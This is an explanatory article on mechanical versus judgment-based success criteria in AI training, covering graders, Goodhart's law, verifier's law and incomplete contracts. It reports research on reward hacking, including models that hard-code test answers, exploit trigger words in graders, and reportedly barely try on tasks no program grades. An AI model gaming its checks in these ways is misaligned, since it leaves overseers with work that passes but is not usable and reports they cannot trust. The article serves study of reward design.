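# Mechanically Checkable and Judgment-Based Success Criteria in AI Alignment

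## How a training signal defines success

A success criterion is the stated rule for deciding whether an attempt at a task counts as good or bad. Every method of training or testing an AI system needs one. A computer program can apply some criteria by itself, such as whether the answer to a sum matches the answer key or whether a piece of software passes its tests. Other criteria, such as whether an essay is clear or a research plan is sound, require judgment from a person or a model standing in for one. The distinction matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, because developers use success criteria to shape a model's behaviour as well as to score it.

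Most of these systems are large language models. A model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It answers by drawing a continuation at random according to those probabilities, so the same question may get different answers. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then usually on examples of good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that they do this because there is rarely a single correct response for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, and because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

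### One round of training

Suppose a shop asks a model to write a function that removes duplicate customer records. In one round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, perhaps anywhere from four to 64. A grader gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine the probabilities of its outputs) to make attempts like the above-average ones more likely and attempts like the below-average ones less likely. The updated model moves on to the next batch of tasks, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes this loop for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

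In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward from a check. The training loop is the same no matter what does the grading.

The reward is a single number with no explanation. The algorithm reinforces an attempt that earned 1 by luck as strongly as one that earned 1 for elegant code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, points out that the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same reward, because the algorithm works by comparing attempts.

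### Goal, criterion and grader

The intended goal, the success criterion and the grader are easy to confuse. The intended goal is what the people setting the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a shop may want a customer list with one record for each customer and nobody missing. The success criterion is the stated rule, such as that a function must return the expected list on six test files. The grader is whatever applies the rule to an attempt, in this case a program that runs the function on the six files and compares the results with the expected lists.

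Now suppose that one attempt compares customers by email address alone and deletes all but the first record for each address. No two people in the test files happen to share an address, so the function passes. In use it would erase every husband who shares an account with his wife. This is a false pass: the grader accepts an attempt that misses the intended goal. Another attempt finds the duplicates perfectly but returns the remaining customers in alphabetical order, where the tests expect the original order. The shop would not care about the order, yet the grader gives 0. This is a false fail, the rejection of an attempt that meets the goal. (The technical literature mostly writes "false positive" and "false negative".)

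A false pass can come from the grader or from the criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two in open-ended tasks. Sometimes the grader credits an item that better graders reject, and sometimes even a grader that applies the list of items correctly favours a response that is worse overall. A better grader fixes only the first problem. The email function above is an example of the second, because it would pass the six files however carefully anyone ran them.

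The intended goal is not always settled either. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem by faulty steps. With the same grader, that attempt is a success if the goal is the right answer and a false pass if the goal is valid reasoning.

### How training magnifies a rare false pass

An invented example shows how a small flaw in the grader affects the training loop. Suppose that at the start 9% of attempts solve the duplicate-records task, 1% exploit a weakness in the tests (perhaps by recognising the six files and returning stored answers for them), and 90% fail. The false-pass rate, which is the share of bad attempts that the grader accepts, is 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. Because only 10% of all attempts earn any reward, one in ten rewarded attempts is an exploit, even though most people would call a grader with this false-pass rate good.

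Mroueh analysed the update for an idealised model that can represent any set of probabilities. In this case, the update multiplies the starting probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor and reduces the share of rejected ones. Solutions and exploits therefore become more likely by the same factor, and their ratio stays at nine to one.

| Stage | Solves the task | Exploits the flaw | Fails | Pass rate the developer sees |
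|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Midway | 45% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Near the limit | 90% | 10% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The exploit has become ten times as common, even though training never rewarded it more than honest work. (Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which stops this growth earlier.) On a harder task, where only 0.1% of attempts solve the problem and 1% exploit the flaw, the same calculation gives about 9% solutions and 91% exploits.

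Experiments on coding tasks fit this reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models trained on easier problems adopted exploits more slowly and ended with fewer. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the result, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the exploits. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that exploits became dominant sooner when tasks ran from easy to hard than under many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard tasks late in training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with exploits.

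The constant ratio is an idealisation, and in real training the ratio can move in either direction. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, proved that under GRPO the more common of two accepted strategies tends to grow relative to the rarer one, and does so faster as the gap between them widens. With the honest solution at 9% and the exploit at 1%, this should favour the honest solution, but only if the 9% is a single strategy. If the honest attempts are spread over a dozen methods and the exploit is one trick, the exploit may be the most common accepted strategy.

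Chance also matters, because the algorithm can reinforce only behavior that appears in the model's attempts. An exploit with a 1% probability per attempt has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 attempts and about a 47% chance in a group of 64. Deng and colleagues found that exploits became dominant earlier when the model made more attempts per task. They also found that the starting rate of exploits alone does not determine the timing, because some models that exploited more at the start took longer to reach the point where half of all attempts were exploits.

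In a controlled experiment at ETH Zurich, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained small models on decimal sums, where a correct grader is easy to build, and added known faults to the grader. One faulty version accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, the false-pass rate had risen to nearly 1. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so rewards within each group barely differed, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct grader.

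Another version accepted any response containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the front and then did mostly correct arithmetic, though accuracy again levelled off early. With "python", they began writing imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Some rare triggers did no harm. Phrases that seldom appeared at first and tended to accompany wrong answers faded out, because correct answers earned the same reward more often.

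False fails, in which a correct answer is rejected, did less damage in these arithmetic tasks. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both still learned the arithmetic, but later. Random errors also mostly slow learning, because a model cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

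### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

This general pattern is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote in 1976 that achievement tests can be a fair guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but lose that value when the goal of teaching becomes raising scores.

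Reinforcement learning is designed to use its measure of success as a training target. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explicitly states the underlying premise that if the reward in use is a good proxy for the true reward, raising the proxy will also raise the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when this premise fails and a model scores well on the criterion in a way that defeats the intended goal. In the standard example, a boat trained in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The term "reward hacking" does not imply intent, since the boat had no concept of a race and a language model can return stored answers without any concept of cheating.

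*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one way of behaving to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

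Such safe simplifications are fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible way of behaving is allowed, including choosing actions at random, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Otherwise, some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The proof does not establish whether a given training run will ever encounter such a change, and the paper describes its definition as conservative.

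The exploits that models find are often crude. In one of Deng and colleagues' settings, the prompt showed a few example tests. One model was asked to count the ways of colouring a grid, and it wrote a function that returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. At first, this kind of hard-coding was less common than wrong programs that looked sincere and happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate as training went on. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that one coding model's rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 0.04 to 0.41 over two stages of training.

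### The same criterion as a measure

A flawed criterion does far less harm when developers use it only to measure a model than when they train on it. Suppose they run the six test files once on the untrained model from the example and change nothing afterwards. The score is 10% and the true success rate is 9%, an error of one percentage point. If they instead train on those files until the score reaches 100%, the true success rate is 90%, or 9% on the harder task. The tests have the same flaw in every case, but training shifts the model's attempts towards those that the flaw allows to pass.

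For this reason, a grader's error rate measured before training is a poor guide to its error rate during training. Gupta and Joshi observe that nearly all published error rates for graders come from a fixed set of outputs. They cite one model, grading without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, so it probably gives only a rough idea of how much a grader's error rate shifts within a single training run.

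Researchers can train a model on one criterion and hold back a better one to check the results. In its coding experiments, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains the model on one set of tests and measures the intended objective with a separate "gold" test suite that isn't used in training. An attempt that scores high on the training tests but low on the gold suite counts as a hack. This check works only while the gold suite doesn't influence training or model selection. If a company builds twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best gold score, it is selecting for that score, including any false passes, though much more weakly than thousands of training updates would.

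### Five kinds of grader

Developers use five main kinds of grader, and each would examine something different in the shop's request.

An answer checker compares a final answer with a stored key, while a proof checker verifies a formal proof line by line. If the task were to remove a known number of duplicates from a customer file, an answer checker would check only whether the number of remaining records was correct. A proof checker would verify a proof that no two remaining records match, under whatever definition of "match" someone had written.

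Unit tests are short programs that run a function on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they check the function's behaviour only on those inputs.

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which they would prefer. It would read the code and its explanation, without running anything, and return a single number.

A rubric is a list of items, usually weighted, that a language model grades one at a time. For a coding task, the items might be that the function handles a missing email address, that it keeps the most recent phone number, and that the explanation includes a warning that deletion is permanent.

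Assisted judges are people or weaker models who get help assessing work they could not assess alone. For example, a shop manager who cannot read code might decide whether to accept the function based on a second model's criticism, which includes two real customers that the function would merge by mistake.

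## The difference between a mechanical check and a judgment

Whether a task is a mechanical check or a judgment doesn't depend on whether a person or a program does it. A clerk who counts the words in an essay is doing a mechanical check, while a language model that grades the same essay for clarity is standing in for a judge.

A mechanical check is a success criterion that a grader applies by following a procedure fixed in advance, with no discretion in individual cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines a mechanical method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry out the method with only paper and pencil, and without insight, intuition or ingenuity. When Alan Turing analysed the idea in 1936, "computers" were people who did this kind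 of work for a living.

Immanuel Kant defined judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). In this broad sense, even the clerk judges that a string of letters is a word. A judgment-based criterion also requires discretion, because the rule as written leaves more than one verdict open and the grader has to settle on one. For example, if the shop's rubric requires a clear warning that deletion is permanent and the model's explanation reads "you may want to keep a backup", the grader has to decide whether that is clear enough.

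Writers on AI more often use the word "verifiable", and its meaning varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reserves it for rewards that a deterministic program computes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes non-verifiable tasks as those with no true answer to check against mechanically. But a task can have a true answer and still lack a mechanical way to compare attempts with it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, lists science and mathematics tasks under "verifiable rewards" even though a second model grades the answers. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) does the same for questions about images. In the *Step 3.5 Flash* tests, the model grader led to results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker. In contract theory, a branch of economics,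 a variable is verifiable if people can write enforceable contracts on it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

### What "mechanical" does not imply

Mechanical checks are often objective, deterministic, cheap, precise and correct as well, but they need not be any of these.

Whether an old letter is a forgery is an objective question, but experts still have to judge it by weighing the ink, the handwriting and the phrasing. Conversely, a talent show can choose its winner mechanically by counting votes, even though the votes express taste.

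A deterministic grader always gives the same verdict on the same attempt. A program that tests a sorting function on 100 randomly chosen lists is mechanical but not deterministic, because a function with a rare bug may pass one run and fail the next. A model judge with its randomness switched off is deterministic, but its verdict on an essay's clarity still depends on an interpretation of "clear".

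A person can judge at a glance whether a photograph is blurred, but some mechanical checks would take years. For example, the standard way to find out whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case is to write out each combination of true and false for its variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a textbook mechanical method and adds that it is unworkable for more than a few variables. With 60 variables there are about 1.15 billion billion combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

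Precision is also separate from whether a check is mechanical. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry on law and economics, separates how finely a rule distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies that detail. A requirement of "at least 50 words" is mechanical but crude, while a wine critic who gives one bottle 91 points and another 92 draws a very fine distinction by judgment alone.

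A mechanical check can be consistent and still be wrong. An answer key that misprints 7 × 8 as 54 rejects every correct answer to that question, and a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. Whether a check is mechanical is also separate from whether it is fast or has low noise, two properties that Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists among those that make a task easy to verify.

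### Three places where judgment can enter

People exercise judgment when they choose a criterion. In the duplicate-records example, someone at the shop decided that success meant returning the expected list on six test files, and chose which files to use.

A grader may also need judgment to apply the criterion to a case. Running the six files requires no judgment, but using an answer key may, because attempts do not always use the key's wording. If the key's answer is "the Great Fire of London" and an attempt gives "the 1666 fire that destroyed St Paul's", exact matching wrongly fails the attempt. *StructVRM* (2025) describes a training method that grades multiple-choice answers by exact match but uses a model when grading requires inferring whether two answers mean the same thing.

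An attempt can pass a mechanical check without meeting the intended goal. *Research Update*, which reports a small study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, that attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' own developers in 38% of runs. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. All four passing submissions included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core logic that the developers' tests had missed. The researchers estimated that the passing submissions needed 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks.

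The sample is tiny, the repair times are rough guesses, and both projects have unusually high standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how current agents perform. They do show that a program can apply good tests without error and still not establish whether the work is usable.

### Hard cases

One way to classify a criterion is to imagine a dispute over a verdict. The criterion is mechanical if repeating the procedure would settle the dispute, and judgment-based if someone would have to look at the attempt again and think about it.

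By this test, a person counting words applies a mechanical check, provided the instructions cover awkward cases such as whether "well-known" is one word or two. So does a program that compares a model's answers with an expert's key, such as a radiologist's record of which scans show a tumour. Anyone can look at the key to see whether an answer matches it. It takes another radiologist to judge whether the key is right, but that dispute is about the choice of criterion.

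Trading profit can also be checked mechanically. The grader subtracts the opening balance from the closing balance and needs no answer key, even though nobody knew beforehand which trades would succeed. Market prices reflect the judgments of other traders, but those traders are not judging the attempt. Profit does not necessarily show skill, since a trader who sells insurance against market crashes can make steady gains for years and then lose everything in a week. If the account holds assets with no market price, someone has to estimate their value, so the grading depends partly on judgment.

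Counting user approvals is mechanical, but each approval is one user's judgment of an output, so a new output needs new approvals. A criterion such as "at least 70% of users approve" is therefore judgment-based, whereas the radiologist's key can be used to check any number of new answers to the same scans without further judgment.

The reward model is the hardest case to classify. It learns from human judgments, but once trained it is a fixed program. A patient person could in principle do its arithmetic on paper without any insight, so it satisfies the logicians' definition. Whether the check is mechanical depends on the criterion. If the criterion is "scores above 2.5 on this reward model", the check is mechanical, because running the program again settles any dispute. But developers want responses that people prefer. Under that criterion, the reward model is a substitute for human judgment,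 because running it again cannot show whether people would prefer a response.

The same reasoning applies to a model judge with its randomness switched off. Running it again gives the same verdict, but anyone who doubted that the essay was clear has as much reason to doubt it as before.

### Does every check rest on a judgment?

There is a simple argument that judgment always comes first:

1. Anyone who uses a mechanical check has to choose its procedure from many possible ones.
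2. Following the procedure does not establish that a pass meets the intended goal, as the email function that passed the shop's six files showed.
3. A second check can test the first, for example by comparing its passes with results on a larger set of files. But then someone has to trust the larger set.
4. The series of checks has to stop somewhere.
5. Where it stops, either someone has judged the last check good enough, or nobody has a reason to trust it.
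6. So every mechanical check that people have reason to trust rests on an earlier judgment.

The second premise has exceptions. If the goal is to win at chess, checkmate is the goal itself, so no judgment is needed to tell whether it has been met. Few tasks are like this. Even in chess, a coach who wants a pupil to play instructive games cannot assess them by the result alone.

One objection to this argument is that if a unit test is only somebody's judgment written down, mechanical checks do not seem to differ from judgments.

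It matters when the judgment takes place. A person who writes a test judges once, before the outputs exist, while a person who reviews outputs judges each one. The timing matters because training changes the outputs, searching for ones that score well, including some that the test's author never imagined. Whoever wrote the shop's six files did not think of a function that matches customers by email address alone, but a programmer who reads the trained model's code can see that it would delete one person from every couple with a shared account.

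This reply preserves the distinction but makes it less tidy. Fresh judgment is fallible, and training can favour outputs that mislead the judge, just as it can favour outputs that exploit a test. A reward model also fits partly in both categories. Its criterion is based on judgment, but people supplied all the judgments before the current outputs existed. If developers never update it, no person looks at what training has produced, and in that respect it resembles the radiologist's key. A model judge can at least penalise a fault that nobody listed, though its tendencies are also fixed before training begins.

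### Rules and standards in law

A legislature can forbid driving above 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, or forbid driving at an unreasonable speed, which is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. Someone has to work out what speed is reasonable, either the legislature once, when it writes a rule, or the courts case by case, when they apply a standard. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write and standards more work to apply, which favours rules for situations that arise often.

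AI projects often need more verdicts than people can practically give, and reinforcement learning is an extreme example. A run of 500 steps with 100 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task needs 800,000 verdicts. At two minutes each, human review would take nearly 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, so it is worth spending a week writing tests that can give the verdicts instead.

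A simple speed limit also errs in both directions. It forbids some safe driving on an empty road (like a false fail) and permits some dangerous driving in fog (like a false pass). Kaplow treats a law's complexity separately from its timing. A legislature can set different limits for rain, darkness and school zones, all fixed in advance. Developers can likewise add tests, but in both cases the added detail helps only in situations the drafter foresaw.

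### When only part of a job is measurable

Sometimes a mechanical check is accurate but covers only part of the goal. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in pay. Its opening example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Some teachers cheated. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

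The two economists proved that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus on the measured part. Their proof assumes that the unmeasured part is essential to the job, that effort on one part is interchangeable with effort on the other, and that the worker willingly does some work without a bonus.

In an invented example, a teacher is happy to spend ten hours a week preparing lessons. Beyond that, each hour is more tiresome than the last, and a total of *T* hours costs the teacher the equivalent of (*T* − 10)²/2 dollars. If *x* hours go to test skills and *y* to creative thinking, the lessons are worth 20√(*xy*) dollars to the school, so they are worth nothing if either part is missing.

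| Pay | Hours on test skills | Hours on creative thinking | Value of lessons | Cost to teacher | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Fixed wage plus $4 per hour on test skills | 14 | 0 | $0 | $8 | −$8 |
| Fixed wage plus $10 per hour on either part, if the school could measure both | 10 | 10 | $200 | $50 | $150 |

(The net value leaves out the pay itself, which only moves money from the school to the teacher.)

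On a fixed wage, the teacher has no reason to prefer one part of the job over another, and so divides the time as the school asks. The $4 bonus makes it worthwhile to work up to 14 hours, but each hour spent on creative thinking now means losing $4, so the teacher spends no time on it. A bonus of ten cents would have almost the same effect. The measurement in this example is perfect, so all the harm comes from what it leaves out.

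The result depends on the assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a bonus tied to basic skills becomes more attractive if teaching those skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. They also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

The comparison with AI is loose, since a model receives no wage and does not tire. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to give the model no further training. Rewarding the checkable part of a task could make a model worse at the rest if the two parts compete during training, or better if they support each other, and only experiments can settle which happens.

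### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this economic work to AI by comparing a reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to whatever an AI system does, with a contract. A complete contract would specify the right payment for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts do not. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably did not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

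Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a parallel in reward design for most of them. Drafters cannot think of every circumstance, and thinking of more takes time and money. They may leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court decide, much as developers may plan to revise a reward later. They cannot include some things because no court could observe or verify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, rather than the result of careless engineering.

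*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example of the limits of a mechanical check. A model has to say whether a statement follows from given premises and support its answer with a proof or a refutation, which a program then checks. If the program has only the failed proof, it cannot distinguish an honest mistake about a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one, so it must give both the same reward. To reward the honest mistake more, the developers would have to give the program the true answer as well.

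Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew two practical lessons from the economics of incomplete contracts. The first is that it may be best to weaken or omit the reward for the measurable part of a task, because a designer may reward fetching coffee and forget about the people in the break room, or find speed easier to reward than considerate driving. The second is based on a standard remedy for incomplete contracts, which is to sell the firm to the agent so that the agent bears all the consequences. A system that labels photographs on a social network might likewise be rewarded for the network's size, its revenue or the absence of bad publicity, as well as for its labels. This would capture some harms that a labelling test misses, such as a racist label that offends users. The broader reward would still be a proxy, because it would also reward anything else that raised revenue.

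Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is that AI systems need the ability to predict what a community would condemn in the circumstances, as people do when a contract has gaps. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it, because they know that the contract also has implied terms and that breaking the vase could lead to a deduction, dismissal or shame. But the same person might knock the vase over if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, so no fixed rule about vases would give the right answer in both cases.

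This brings judgment back when the criterion is applied to a particular case. Optimisation remains a problem, because a learned prediction of what people would condemn can have errors that a system could exploit if developers train it against that prediction. People also have courts to settle cases they disagree on, and the paper leaves open whether robots would need their own specialised legal institutions.

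## Which tasks fall on which side

A task belongs on the mechanical side if someone has a mechanical check that follows the intended goal closely enough to train on. Such a check exists for competition mathematics but not for novel writing. Many tasks lie in between, and people can move some of them to the mechanical side by preparing a check in advance.

### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also claimed that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify, and they apply to three of Wei's examples roughly as follows.

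| Property | Sudoku | Adding two 900-digit numbers | Claim that a diet is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Partly, since people weigh long life and enjoyment differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | No, each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the result closely follows quality | Yes | Yes | No, people vary and break their diets |
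| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No, a grid is right or wrong | No, unless the check counts correct digits | Yes, for example by average blood pressure |

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, lack the fifth property. Wei points out that averaging scores across many problems supplies it, because a model that solves 430 of 1,000 puzzles is measurably better than one that solves 410.

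Wei also compares the effort of solving a task with the effort of checking it. Sudoku is much harder to solve than to check. The sum takes about as much effort to check as to solve, because the obvious way to check it is to add the numbers again. The diet is harder to check than to propose, since anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but testing the idea would take years.

The gap is separate from the five properties. Adding 900-digit numbers suits training very well because a computer can check the sum in far less than a second, even though checking takes as much work as adding. Training depends on how much work a check takes in absolute terms. The gap matters when a person has to check the work and doesn't have time to do the whole task.

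According to Wei, the law holds because a fast, reliable check lets a model make many updates, each carrying a lot of information. The essay's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. This problem has all five properties. It has the last one because a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer.

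### A law or a description?

The evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that current evaluations still include too few hard-to-evaluate tasks, although long software projects contain many.

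The wording also protects the law from counterexamples, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. Failing at this task would not count against the law, and neither would any other failure that someone could blame on impossibility.

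Some evidence suggests that the relationship has exceptions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, on about 50,000 human comparisons of answers, which are noisy and have no clear right answer. According to *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay by Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, this training raised people's preference for the model's answers as much as making it over 100 times larger would have.

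In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models spanning three years attempted to reproduce the same research. Later models did steadily better, although the task was hard to verify. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a mechanical check would have had nothing to grade. This is only one task, but it suggests that a task can look unverifiable partly because models are still bad at it.

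Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't usefully grade, which also fits the law. This is one researcher's impression from using the models, and the essay does not establish the cause.

The law therefore works best as a description of reinforcement learning with mechanical checks, together with a plausible explanation. A version of Wei's essay reposted by NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, calls it a "rule" and extends it to physical problems, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, provided that people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale. On this reading, how verifiable a task is depends partly on how much someone spends on measuring it.

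### Why some work is hard to check

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR and writing a novel are hard to verify (cited in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*). Testing a plan for a Mars mission is very expensive, it may take years to learn how valuable a discovery is, and readers disagree about novels.

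Many writers call such tasks "fuzzy", but they define the word differently. *Benchmarking Real Work* applies it to tasks whose goal is unclear, or whose success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. CeSIA's *Oversight*, an AI safety textbook chapter, applies it to tasks for which it is hard to generate a training signal. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Hiring more reviewers would help with some tasks that fit the first two definitions, but it would not correct systematic flaws, because all the reviewers would share them.

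The reasons a task is hard to check are worth separating because they call for different remedies. The simplest is cost. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, but an editor with enough money can pay for the work. Another is delay. A forecast of next year's election can't be checked until the election happens, however large the budget.

Experts may also disagree even when they have all the available evidence. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave economic policy as an example and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. A panel vote would produce a stable verdict, but it would measure what the panel believes rather than whether the policy is good.

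Sometimes the criterion depends on context that nobody has stated. One example, from the discussion under alignment researcher John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is choosing the best fridge for a buyer's long-term values. An outside grader doesn't know those values, and the buyer may be unable to describe them. Asking questions helps with what the buyer could say but hasn't, such as the width of the kitchen door.

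Finally, the attempt may influence the grader. A patient may prefer confident medical advice to correct advice that admits doubt. Developers who train on such preferences reward confidence whether or not the advice is right, and collecting more such preferences makes the problem worse.

Most tasks have more than one of these causes. The table lists the main ones, along with a mechanical check that would cover part of the goal.

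| Task | Main causes of difficulty | A partial mechanical check |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Few, once someone knows the answer | Compare the final answer with the key |
| Fixing a software bug | Unstated context, such as a project's standards | Run the project's tests |
| Writing a long factual essay | Cost | Confirm that each quotation appears in its source |
| Writing secure software | Cost, because one missed hole is enough | Try a list of known attacks |
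| Forecasting an election | Delay | Score the forecast after the vote |
| Giving medical advice | Delay, unstated context, persuasion | Compare with a recorded diagnosis |
| Choosing a fridge for someone | Unstated context | Compare price, size and energy use |
| Writing a strategy memo | Delay, unstated context, persuasion | Score any dated predictions in it |
| Writing a novel | Dispute, persuasion | Count copies sold |
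| Choosing a research direction | Delay, dispute | Count later citations |

The partial checks near the bottom are poor substitutes for the goal. Leike's essay observes that researchers already over-optimise citation counts, and a bestseller list does not rank novels by quality.

### How tasks change sides

The easiest way to make a task checkable is to do some of the work beforehand. A grader with an answer key can check a competition problem without knowing any mathematics. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes such a problem from one that can be checked using only what comes with it, such as a coding task with tests. An answer key is privileged information, meaning someone must have it before training starts. It lets a model practise on solved problems, but it can't be used to grade an attempt at an unsolved one.

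An answer key may also be incomplete. Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players would speed up grading, but a grader who relied on the list alone would wrongly fail anyone who named a player from a small club.

For software, the equivalent of an answer key is a set of tests written in advance, which takes a lot of work to prepare. Pareto's *90 of human expertise is not verifiable* says that one expert may spend 30 to 40 hours developing a single training task, including its check, though Pareto sells this kind of work and has a reason to stress its difficulty. Tests also miss whatever their writers did not think to include. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies that found false passes and false fails in the tests used to grade coding agents (AI systems that carry out software tasks over many steps), and other work that found a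 gap between the resulting rewards and what users wanted.

The remaining option is to wait for the outcome. A strategy memo that nobody can assess today may be much easier to assess in six months, after its predictions have come true or failed. But a training run with 500 updates would take 250 years if each update required a six-month wait. Developers can instead use old decisions with known outcomes, though the model may have read about those outcomes in its training data.

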